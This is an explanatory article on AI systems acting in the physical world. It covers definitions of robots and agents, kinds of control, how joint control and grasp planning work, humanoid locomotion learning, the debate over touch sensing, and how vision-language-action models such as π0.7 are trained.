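# AI systems as agents in the physical world: robots, actuators and networked devices

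## What a robot is, and what counts as acting on its own

A running program by itself changes little except the electrical state of its computer. To change anything outside the computer, it needs an actuator, a part that turns a control signal into a physical effect. Motors are the most familiar actuators, and others include valves, pumps, heaters and electric locks. A robot is the best-known arrangement of actuators under a program's control, but software can also alter its surroundings through a heating system or a networked door.

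A program can also change things in the physical world by getting a person to act, as when a chatbot drafts a building plan that people follow. But a program without a robot doesn't always need a person, because many motors, valves and locks already take commands over a network. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of AI-controlled machines, overstate the case when they write that digital intelligence, meaning AI without a robot, acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

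### The formal definitions

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators and "a degree of autonomy" that performs at least one of locomotion, manipulation and positioning. Locomotion is moving from place to place, manipulation is moving or changing objects by contact, and positioning is putting something where it needs to be. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention.

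Arms bolted to a factory floor, wheeled platforms and powered suits that people wear all fit ISO's definition of a robot. The robot includes its control system, so the software is part of the robot. The definition does not require AI, learning or a human shape. A server running a chatbot is not a robot, because it has no mechanism to move. ISO has a separate term, "robotic device", for mechanisms that use robot technology but do not meet the full definition. Its examples include a remote manipulator that a person steers, a gripper on its own and an unpowered exoskeleton.

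ISO's definition requires "a degree of autonomy" but sets no minimum. Roboticists disagree about how broadly to define a robot. Robohub's *Why is it so difficult to define robot* starts from the observation that a definition based only on enabling technologies, such as sensors and computation, would include nearly everything from a toaster to a house. ISO excludes most of these by requiring the machine to move itself, handle things or position them.

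The term "industrial robot" is narrower. It means an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator (in practice, an arm) with at least three programmable axes of motion, for automation in an industrial setting. This excludes robot vacuum cleaners, drones, machines built for a single job and, by an explicit note, medical robots. The industrial robot includes the controller and the equipment for programming the arm, but not the welding gun or gripper at its end, which belongs to the larger "industrial robot system". The definition does not use the word "autonomy". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, explains that its members use the ISO definitions when they compile national figures, so their counts of industrial robots cover programmable arms regardless of how autonomous they are.

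ISO's draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition of a robot word for word and adds a note that classifies robots by intended use as industrial, service or medical. Voting on the draft closed on May 1, 2026.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

On an older and shorter definition, a robot is something that senses, thinks and acts. The security writer Bruce Schneier repeats this classical definition in *The World as a Robot* (2023) and stretches it to cover the whole internet. The three steps form a cycle. Sensors turn some physical state into data. For example, an encoder reads the angle of a joint, or a camera records the table in front of a robot arm. A program uses the data to choose the next action, and actuators carry it out. The sensors then register the resulting change in the world, and the cycle starts again.

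In the early 1980s, the usual robot design ran the steps of the cycle in sequence. One system built a model of the surroundings, a second made a plan and a third executed it. In the mid-1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks instead stacked simple layers, each with its own short loop from sensor to motor. Current robots can have a large AI model at any point in the cycle. According to *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, such a model may turn camera images into a list of objects, split an instruction like "clear the table" into a sequence of skills, or handle every step from image to motor command.

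People sometimes shorten all this to "a robot is software with actuators", which is right about the importance of software. IEEE's *Robots*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, points out that robots differ from simpler machines because one robot can do different tasks when someone changes only its software. An arm that could only stack boxes last year may sort laundry this year with the same motors, so progress in AI can make existing machines more capable.

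But the phrase omits sensing, and therefore feedback, the use of a measured result to correct the next command. Suppose a program sends a gripper to where a cup should be, but someone has moved the cup three centimetres. Without a sensor, the gripper closes on air and the program continues through every later step (lift, carry, pour) without the cup. With a camera or a force sensor, the program can detect the miss and try again. For soft robots, which are made of flexible material, IEEE reports that sensing and feedback control are the two capabilities that separate a true robot from a passive mechanism.

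The phrase also leaves out the robot's body. Every arm has a rated load, the most it can carry in normal conditions without its performance getting worse, and no program can raise it. An arm also doesn't go exactly where its program sends it. The ISO draft defines accuracy as the gap between the pose a program commands and the average of the poses the robot attains. Some physical actions are also very hard to program. euRobotics' *What a robot is* gives the example of lifting a glass of wine, a very complex act that people take for granted because they shape the hand and adjust to the liquid's shifting weight without conscious thought.

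### Agents, in the technical sense

The technical meaning of "agent" is also based on the sense-decide-act cycle, though in ordinary speech the word suggests a mind with purposes. The definition that fits best here comes from Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later.

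The last condition, that a system's actions affect what it senses later, excludes programs that a looser definition would count as agents. A popular textbook definition requires only that an agent perceive through sensors and act through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that this makes every program an agent if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Their counterexample is a payroll program, which takes in hours and puts out cheques. The cheques do not normally alter what the program reads next, and it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings. For example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a room without light, because it cannot sense anything there.

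They place the thermostat at the bottom of the scale. It has one sense, one action and a trivial control rule, yet it meets every condition because it reads the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it reads next. They accept this result but concede that a class that includes both thermostats and people is too large to be useful without further distinctions. They also discuss a different definition, from José Brustoloni, which requires purposeful action in the real world and so excludes software altogether.

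"An agenda of its own" is the condition most likely to mislead, because Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer has built in. In a later paper, *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) calls the thermostat's tendency to keep the temperature within a range its single "drive", and adds that the drive is hardwired into the mechanism. The agenda is the thermostat's own only in the sense that the mechanism producing it is inside the thermostat. An agenda of this kind doesn't require wishes or experience, so calling an AI system an agent in this sense leaves open whether it is conscious or wants anything.

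Franklin also separates agents from instruments. A hammer changes the nail and a car changes its position, but the carpenter and the driver are the ones acting. Whether a machine that can drive itself part of the time is an agent or an instrument depends on whether the machine or a person is in control at the moment.

### Four kinds of control

In automation, the oldest arrangement, a machine carries out a procedure that someone fixed in advance. Fong (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, an overview of NASA's work, notes that a system can be automated without being autonomous, because automation needs a plan from outside, while autonomy means achieving goals independently of external control. Fong's example of autonomy is the Curiosity rover on Mars, which can drive from one point to another using stereo cameras and a route it plans on board. Fong also stresses that autonomy is different from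 AI, though it may use AI.

Warehouses use both kinds. IEEE's *Robotics And Robots* contrasts older guided vehicles, which follow tracks or magnetic stripes, with mobile robots that map the floor and avoid obstacles. The two may carry identical loads, but if a pallet is left in the aisle, the guided vehicle has to wait until somebody moves it, while the mobile robot can look for a way round.

The ISO draft defines teleoperation as real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site. Its examples are bomb disposal, space station assembly, underwater inspection and surgery. The machine may be sophisticated and the operator may be on another continent, but the operator still decides how the robot moves.

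Remote assistance looks similar to teleoperation from the street, but differs in who steers. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the main standard on levels of driving automation, gave an example in an interview with Brooke and Visnic (2021), in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*. A driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and signals a control centre. If a person there steers it round with a joystick, using the car's cameras, that is remote driving, a form of teleoperation. If the person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance. The British Standards Institution draws the same boundary in its definition of remote assistance (BSI, 2023), which covers providing information or advice but excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention.

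A machine is autonomous when it carries out a task based on what it senses, without a person deciding or steering along the way. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and real machines combine it with other kinds of control. The ISO draft has a "semi-autonomous mode" in which a program and a person give inputs at the same time, and either may override the other. For example, the person can take over the steering, or the program can block a command that would cause a collision.

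### Four cases

A household thermostat has a sensor, a rule and an actuator. Schneier observes in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* that the point of a smart thermostat is to control the furnace and the air conditioner rather than to record the temperature. The thermostat is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's test, and it even has autonomy in ISO's sense, for one very small task. It is not a robot, because it does not travel, or handle or position anything.

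A pre-programmed welding arm in a car plant is an industrial robot in the full ISO sense, but with respect to the car it is automation rather than an agent. In the simplest installation, a programmer has stored a series of poses and the arm runs through them on every car body. Sensors in the joints keep the arm on its path, so one could call each joint controller an agent on the level of the thermostat, but they provide feedback only about the arm. If a body arrives two centimetres out of place, the arm welds in the wrong spot and carries on. How well it works therefore depends on how precisely the factory positions each body.

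A humanoid steered by a person is harder to classify, such as one whose arms copy those of an operator wearing a headset and hand controllers. If the machine can only work this way, ISO calls it a robotic device. If it also has an autonomous mode, it is still a robot, because ISO expressly allows mobile robots to have remote control as well. While steering, the operator decides what the hands do, even if software keeps the machine balanced. A video of such a session is good evidence of what the motors, joints and fingers can do, but not that a program could have chosen the same movements. Viewers usually cannot tell from the video whether an operator or a program was in control.

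The fourth case is a language model that can send commands to an electric door lock. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* contrasts language-model agents, which act in digital space on email and calendars, for example, with robot models, which act physically. This case falls between the two. The model has no body and the lock can move only its own bolt, so neither is a robot in any ordinary sense, but a command from the model changes whether a person can walk into a building.

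The same model controlling the same lock may or may not be an agent, depending on the arrangement around it. If someone types "unlock the door", the model passes on the command and the program ends, then the model is closer to the payroll program or Franklin's hammer. If it runs all day, reads a camera and a door sensor, decides whom to admit and checks that the bolt has moved, it meets the definition of an agent.

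### Three questions to ask of any system

Labelling a system is therefore less informative than describing what it can move, how often it succeeds, and how much people help it.

An AI system's actuators limit how heavy an object it can move, how far and how precisely. How far an actuator can move is a poor guide to its consequences. The lock, for example, travels only a few centimetres but can have large consequences.

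A system's success rate is the share of trials in which it completes the whole task, by a criterion stated beforehand. The whole task matters because errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). The number of trials also matters. Nine successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 55% to nearly 100%.

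Demonstrations of robots leave out the amount of human help more often than any other figure. ISO notes that a machine's independence from humans is one way to judge its degree of autonomy for a particular application, but the ISO vocabulary sets no general unit for measuring it. A simple measure is the number of interventions per operating hour or per task attempted. An intervention is any time a person takes over, corrects, resets or rescues the machine during a task.

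Interventions per hour and interventions per task can rank machines differently. If a robot clears 40 tables in five hours and people step in ten times, it needs two interventions per hour, or 0.25 per table. If a slower robot clears ten tables in the same time with five interventions, it needs only one per hour but 0.5 per table, twice as many as the first robot. For a given job, the figure per task is usually more informative, while the figure per hour shows how many machines one attendant could look after.

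Neither figure shows how long the help lasted. If a person steers a humanoid for a full hour, that strictly counts as one intervention. A fair account would add the share of operating time during which a person was steering. It would count requests for remote assistance separately, since the machine still controls its own movements during those. It would also include the rule for whether a task that needed a rescue counts as a success. If a robot drops every third cup and an attendant hands it back, its success rate could be 100% or 67%, depending on that rule.

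## From a command to a movement

The instruction "pick up the cup" contains none of the numbers that a robot's motors need. Traditionally, software works these out in steps: it locates the cup, chooses a grasp, finds the joint angles that would put the hand in position, plans a path and controls each motor along the way. Some newer robots use trained models for most of these steps, but their motors still need final commands.

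### From the cup to the joint angles

*A Rapid Deployment Pipeline for Autonomous Humanoid Grasping Based on Foundation Models* (Yan, Liao and Ye, 2026) describes the whole process by which a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, picks up a drink bottle. A camera records colour and depth. One neural network draws a box around the bottle, and another fits a 3D model of the bottle, made from a single photograph, to that part of the image. The result is a pose, six numbers that give the bottle's position and orientation. The position estimate varied by about 1 mm while the bottle stood still in full view, and by 6.4 mm when something partly hid it. The 3D models were less reliable for glossy and transparent objects, so a drinking glass would probably be harder to pick up than a mug.

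A robot can hold a cup by the rim, the body or the handle, but in any given scene many of the possible grasps won't work. *GraspGen-X* (Han, Chao and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to propose many hand poses and another to score them. A motion planner then discards any pose that the arm cannot reach or that would cause a collision. On an industrial arm with a gripper that was absent from the training data, the system picked up isolated objects in 85.7% of trials and objects on a cluttered shelf in 71.4%. The shelf result was lower partly because clutter rules out most of the candidate poses.

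A grasp specifies where the hand should be, but motors can only turn joints. Calculating the hand's position from the joint angles is straightforward. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe it as chaining together one transformation after another. Inverse kinematics is the reverse problem of finding joint angles that put the hand in a given pose. Take a flat arm with two 30 cm links, and a cup 40 cm in front of the shoulder and 20 cm above it. The law of cosines gives the elbow angle:

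cos(elbow) = (0.4² + 0.2² − 0.3² − 0.3²) / (2 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.11

The elbow has to bend by about 84°, but it can bend either way. The upper arm can point 15° below the horizontal with the forearm bent up, or 68° above it with the forearm bent down, and the hand ends up in the same place. If the cup were more than 60 cm from the shoulder, the hand could not reach it.

Real robot arms often have seven joints, one more than the six numbers that describe a pose, so many sets of joint angles may fit one grasp. In *Vision-Based 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation for Robot Cloth Unfolding* (2026), the software chooses the most promising grasp that has a valid set of joint angles. If no grasp has one, the robot moves the arm holding the cloth and looks again.

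The planner then finds an obstacle-free route from the current joint angles to the new ones. In the G1's route, the hand rises, approaches, descends, closes and lifts. The Washington slides recommend paths without sudden jumps in acceleration, because joints follow smooth paths more closely.

### One joint in numbers

The planner sends each joint a stream of target angles, and a controller turns each target into a torque, or turning force, in newton metres (N·m). A common rule for this is the proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

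torque = Kp × (target angle − angle) − Kd × (joint speed)

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a shock absorber. Yan and colleagues set Kp to 60 and Kd to 1.5. Suppose the elbow is at rest at 0.50 radians and the target is 0.60, about 6° away. The torque is 60 × 0.10 = 6 N·m. A moment later, the elbow has reached 0.58 radians and is moving at 2 radians per second. The torque is now 60 × 0.02 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.8 N·m, so the motor is already braking. The motor's electronics convert the commanded torque into a current. If the motor and its gears produce 2 N·m per ampere, the 6 N·m command needs 3 amperes.

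This rule leaves an error whenever the joint carries weight. If holding up the forearm and the cup takes 3 N·m, the "spring" has to stay stretched by 3/60 = 0.05 radians, and a hand 30 cm from the elbow hangs 1.5 cm too low. Engineers can add a term that builds up for as long as an error remains, or they can raise Kp. *Inverse kinematics and motion planning*, part of the guide to the Genesis World robot simulator, sets Kp to 4,500 for the stiffest joints of a Franka arm, a common laboratory model. That would reduce the sag to 0.2 mm. But the same settings cap the torque at 87 N·m, which the controller reaches at an error of just over 1°, so the target has to advance in small steps.

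### Why the layers run at different speeds

The joint controller has to repeat its calculation quickly, because damping based on a late measurement can make the joint shake. The G1's motors have their own electronics, which run the feedback loop faster than the robot's main computer can exchange messages with them. *KPI* (2026), which describes a control system for humanoids, reports that the robot oscillated when the full control law was run through the main computer, because the speed readings were out of date by the time they were used.

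Large AI models are too slow for this job. At eight updates per second, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 6 cm between updates, enough to knock over the cup. At 200 updates per second, it travels 2.5 mm. *Helix*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, describes a control system split in two for this reason. "System 2" is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on images and text. Seven to nine times per second, it takes in a camera image and the spoken or typed command and produces a list of numbers that represents the goal. "System 1" is a policy with 80 million parameters, a function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. It combines the latest goal with new images 200 times per second.

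The goal is always slightly out of date by the time System 1 uses it, so Figure built the same delay into the training, which used about 500 hours of teleoperated movement. Helix has no separate programs for locating the cup or ranking grasps. But System 1 outputs wrist poses rather than joint angles for the arm, so other software still has to calculate those angles using inverse kinematics.

Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the company extended the design to the legs a year later. Arms and legs are hard to control separately, because lifting a bowl shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. In Helix 02, System 1 sets target angles for every joint. A new learned controller called "System 0", with 10 million parameters, sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times per second to keep the robot balanced while it follows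 those targets. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code.

Figure's video shows the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes. The company counts 61 actions and reports no human intervention. It published the video as a demonstration and gave no success rate over repeated attempts.

### How robots learned to walk in simulation

Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and more than 200,000 environments at once. Learning of this kind has changed how humanoids walk. Engineers used to write equations for a simplified robot, for example treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that humanoids in 2015 fell over constantly. Engineers now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and adjusts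 its policy to earn a higher score.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025) trained walking policies in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, which simulated thousands of robots in parallel. Each simulated robot earns points for moving at the commanded speed and staying upright. It loses points for a tilted torso, crossed feet and jerky commands, and a fall ends the attempt. The score has fewer than ten terms, while earlier recipes often had more than twenty.

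A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so engineers deliberately vary the simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.5 and changed the body's mass by −2 to +5 kg. It also varied motor strength, delayed commands and gave the simulated robots random shoves. A policy that keeps the robot upright under all these conditions has a good chance of working on a real floor, whose friction probably lies within that range.

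Wu and colleagues then moved their policies to a physical humanoid with 12 leg joints, without further training on it. Unlike the simulator, the real robot cannot directly measure its forward speed, so the team set that input to zero and relied on the last 21 sets of sensor readings, from which the policy can work out roughly how the body is moving. The robot walked, ran, jumped and climbed stairs. The policy chose only target angles, 50 times per second, and a PD controller turned them into torques 500 times per second.

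Better motors also helped. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta that a robot with conventional motors broke whenever its policy made a mistake. His group pioneered electric motors that yield on impact, and these have become cheaper and easier to buy. Walking is still not fully solved. When Quanta asked two leading humanoid engineers whether their companies' robots could handle any stairs or doorway, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved.

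### Why contact is harder

A walking robot mostly touches a stiff, fixed floor, but a hand touches things that slide, tip over, bend and squash, and a small error can ruin a grasp. In *DreamControl* (2025), a simulated G1 picked up an object in 95.4% of 1,000 random scenes. On the real robot, the hand sometimes nudged the object and then missed it, because the software located the object only at the start. The team had to slow the motion down. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists friction, squishy materials and lighting among the details that make a task that is easy in a simulator fail in reality.

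Under the PD rule, a high Kp makes a joint stiff, which keeps it accurate in free air but can make it crush what it touches. Suppose a hand at the end of a 30 cm forearm comes down on a table that is 1 cm higher than in the planner's model. The elbow stops about 0.033 radians short of its target. With Kp at 60, the motor applies 2 N·m, and the hand presses on the table with about 7 newtons, the weight of a 700-gram object. With Kp at 4,500, the controller commands 150 N·m, but the motor's torque is capped at 87 N·m, so the hand presses with 290 newtons, the weight of about 30 kg.

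For more than 40 years, engineers have had a remedy, which is to program the arm to behave as if it had a spring whose stiffness depends on direction. Kuindersma's example is a robot writing on a whiteboard, with a soft spring towards the board and a stiff one along its surface. This works well for fixed industrial jobs, but it requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings, so it is hard to generalise. Many robots move slowly instead. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car at low speed, when controlling the car's position is enough to control where the chair goes.

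### The dispute over touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks criticises the plan to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. He names Figure and Tesla as the companies most committed to it. He agrees with his colleague Benjie Holson that demonstrations recorded by teleoperation are also poor data, because teleoperation provides no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm.

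Brooks argues mainly from history. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers converted the raw signal into a suitable form, using techniques that people had developed for recording it or transmitting it to other people. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, yet human hands depend on touch. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long with her fingertips numbed. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

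Agrawal argues in Woods (2025), *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal*, that most robot programs specify where a hand should go, whereas people manipulate things through forces. He told Quanta that robot limbs are also heavier and stiffer than human ones, so small position errors do more damage to delicate objects. Kuindersma added that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to learn intelligent force control.

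There are two good replies to this. The first is that today's robot hardware can do a great deal when a person steers it, which is why Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, told Quanta that it is "exceptional". Teleoperators usually feel little or nothing through the robot's hands, so their results show what is possible with very little touch. The second is that language models learned to use language from text alone, when many researchers had expected them to need experience of the world. One of Brooks's readers asked whether robots might similarly learn dexterity from enough video, but also pointed out that no dataset of physical skill comes close to the size of the internet.

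Robots that rely on cameras have gone further than a reader of the essay might expect. The original Helix took no input from touch sensors, yet Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar household items. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta that her team was surprised how far robots could get with cameras alone. But picking things up is a relatively easy test, because the camera can usually see what matters.

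The best evidence on harder tasks is a controlled experiment at the Toyota Research Institute, reported in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained one robot arm on about 200 successful demonstrations per task, with and without a wrist camera and with and without cheap touch pads on its two fingers. All versions also had cameras with a wider view. Each success rate below comes from 60 trials.

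| Task | No wrist camera or touch | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe at least half the marks off a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

The robot did better with touch than with the wrist camera on all three tasks, although the difference for the plug could be chance. Touch made no difference when the robot put a rigid block in a box, which it did with 60% success either way. So Brooks is right that cameras miss information that matters, at least when fingers or a bag hide the contact. He had used reaching into a bag as an example when replying to a reader who mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently.

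The same experiment weakens Brooks's more pessimistic claim that touch first needs its own science of recording and processing. The two pads had 1,024 sensing points between them, about as many as the receptors in one human fingertip. Feeding the readings into a standard image-recognition network as small greyscale images was enough to produce large gains. The experiment used only one robot and one type of sensor, but other groups report similar results. *SimpleTouch* (2026) adds touch to a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a model trained on images and text. It averaged 77.5% over six tasks, with only 50 demonstrations of each. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), which predicts upcoming touch signals, averaged 95% on four tasks with real robots.

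A robot may not need touch sensors after training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used a policy with touch sensing as the teacher for one that had only cameras. On four real tasks, the camera-only policy succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained without the touch-sensing teacher. This supports Brooks's complaint about the training data more than his complaint about the hands.

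Figure has since added touch sensing, and the fingertips of its newer robot detect forces as small as three grams. The palms also contain cameras. In the company's videos, the robot picks a single pill out of an organiser, unscrews a bottle cap, pushes 5 ml out of a syringe and takes small metal parts from a cluttered box. These tasks require much finer movements than folding a towel, but Figure gives no success rates for them. Even with both touch and a wrist camera, the Toyota arm failed to insert the plug half the time, so robots are still far from human dexterity.

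### Strength, battery life, wear and cost

A robot arm's motors have to lift the arm itself as well as its load. *Sim4RAD* (2026), a design tool for robot arms, gives the example of a 10 kg arm holding 5 kg up to 40 cm away. The most heavily loaded shoulder joint needs about 38 N·m of torque to hold the arm still, and the load accounts for about half of that (5 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 20 N·m).

Motors also overheat, so a robot that can lift a heavy box once may be unable to do it all afternoon. *RAIPAL* (2026) describes a strong humanoid arm whose upper-arm motor can produce 180 N·m for 26 seconds but only 56 N·m for half an hour. For comparison, the paper puts the maximum shoulder torque of a strong 80 kg man at about 115 N·m.

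Holding a weight in place drains a robot's battery, because a motor without a brake needs current to produce torque even when it isn't moving. Walking also uses a lot of energy. Brooks notes that people store energy in their tendons and reuse it on the next step, while most humanoids rely on powerful motors to stay balanced. A robot with a 2 kWh battery that draws 500 watts on average runs for four hours. Scientific American reports that UBTECH's Walker S2, a Chinese factory humanoid, can swap its own battery. This shortens its breaks but doesn't make each charge last longer.

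Robot fingers also wear out. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most robots still have simple two-fingered grippers or suction cups. Touch sensors add another part to maintain, and Yang and colleagues found that replacing the sensor pads changed the baseline readings.

Making a robot bigger makes it more dangerous. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold, and so does the energy of a limb moving at the same speed. Brooks therefore advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking humanoid.

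Prices are unlikely to fall the way computing prices have, because motors and gears have to move real loads. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that current machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so the price might eventually fall to a quarter of today's.

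## Robot models trained on demonstrations

The Toyota arm that took a marker out of a bag had learned that one task from about 200 demonstrations. Engineers use the same kind of training on a much larger scale to build a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, usually on several kinds of robot. They start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet, so the VLA can respond to words and objects that no demonstration covered.

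Google introduced the method in July 2023 with RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) recounts RT-2's history. Workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 short tasks. Google then trained an existing vision-language model to answer a camera image and an instruction with numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which set the gripper's next position, angle and opening. RT-2 could move a cola can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she appeared in none of the robot data. Five roboticists left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence. In October 2024 the company released its first general policy, π0, which it had trained on public data and its own recordings from eight kinds of robot.

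The company's π0.7, from April 2026, is a good example of how a recent VLA works because the paper *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the model's training in detail.

### From recordings to a policy

A recorded demonstration is like a table with one row for each instant. Each row holds the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's command, such as a set of target joint angles. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands per second, so a one-minute demonstration of folding a shirt gives 3,000 rows. A person then labels the recording with a description such as "fold the shirt".

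The engineers take a vision-language model, in this case Google's open Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and attach a smaller network called an action expert. The action expert has 860 million parameters, which brings the total to about 5 billion. It reads the larger network's internal activity and outputs movements. Training adjusts the parameters to achieve

max E[log π(a_t:t+H | o, C)]

Here π is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of actions. The term a_t:t+H is the sequence of actions the operator took over the next H steps, o is what the robot has recently sensed, C is the prompt, and E is the average over all the recordings. Training makes the operators' recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy. The logarithm heavily penalizes the policy for assigning a near-zero probability to something an operator did. The formula has no term for whether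 the shirt ended up folded, so a policy trained this way will imitate clumsy demonstrations as readily as good ones.

The predicted sequence is called an action chunk. π0.7 predicts 50 steps at a time, or one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images.

Chunks are useful because the neural network is slow. One prediction takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and in 127 milliseconds the robot needs six more commands. It takes them from the old chunk while the network computes the next one. The team simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that a late chunk would still join smoothly onto the movement in progress.

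The disadvantage is that the robot can't react to new events until the next chunk arrives. If a cup slips just after the cameras capture an image, the arm may continue its planned motion for another half second. The industrial arms in the company's tests take only 20 commands per second, so 25 steps last 1.25 seconds.

### Flow matching

Two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, need 14 numbers per step, so a 50-step chunk contains 700 numbers. A network that outputs a single best guess for all of them can fail when demonstrators move in different ways. Suppose a bottle stands between the hand and a cup, and half the demonstrators reached around it on the left and half on the right. The guess with the smallest average squared error is midway between the two routes, which sends the hand into the bottle.

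Flow matching avoids this problem by turning random numbers into an action in several small steps. During training, the computer takes a true action chunk a from a recording and some random noise ε of the same size. It picks a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

mixture = s·a + (1 − s)·ε

When s is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when s is 1 it is the true action. The network receives the mixture, the value of s, the robot's observations and the prompt, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the action a. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the training error as the squared distance between the network's output and a − ε.

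For example, suppose a single joint has a true target of 0.60 radians, with noise of −0.40 and s = 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × (−0.40) = −0.15, and the correct output is 0.60 − (−0.40) = 1.00. Three quarters of the path remains, so adding 0.75 × 1.00 to −0.15 gives the target of 0.60.

When the robot is working, there is no true action to mix in, so the computer starts from fresh noise. It gets a direction from the network, moves a fifth of the way along it, and repeats this until it has an action chunk after five rounds. In the bottle example, the first steps head somewhere between the two routes because the noise gives little indication of which to take. As the mixture gets closer to one route, the network's predictions point increasingly towards it. The final action therefore goes left or right depending on the starting noise, and rarely down the middle.

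The action expert's errors don't alter the larger network, which instead learns from the same movements translated into tokens, the units in which it originally learned text. Learning from tokens makes its training more stable.

### Telling the model how well to do the task

Because imitation copies mistakes, engineers usually discard poor recordings. Ai and colleagues kept them to train π0.7, including failed attempts and thousands of steps of movement that earlier models had produced on their own. They labelled the recordings with each attempt's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at a given moment. A prompt might give the task as "peel vegetables" and the current subtask as "pick up the peeler", then specify quality 5 and no mistakes. The team also requests a speed that only 15% of the training attempts at that task exceeded.

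The researchers tested the labels by training eight models from scratch to fold T-shirts and shorts. They trained one model with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the human demonstrations, and all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without labels, adding the worse demonstrations could reduce performance.

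The prompt can also include pictures of the goal. An image of the gripper already on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door". A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces these pictures from the current camera views and the subtask. It makes new ones whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100s, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. During training, the team randomly left out parts of the prompt, so π0.7 also works without goal images or with only a plain instruction.

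### What π0.7 can do

On tasks in its training data, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time. It matched specialist models that the company had tuned separately, by reinforcement learning, to make espresso, build cardboard boxes and fold laundry. It was faster than the specialists at building boxes and at folding the hardest laundry. π0.7 had no extra training for any of these tasks, but its training data included attempts by the specialists. Performance fell on every task when Ai and colleagues left out all the data from robots acting on their own, so some of π0.7's skill came from the specialists.

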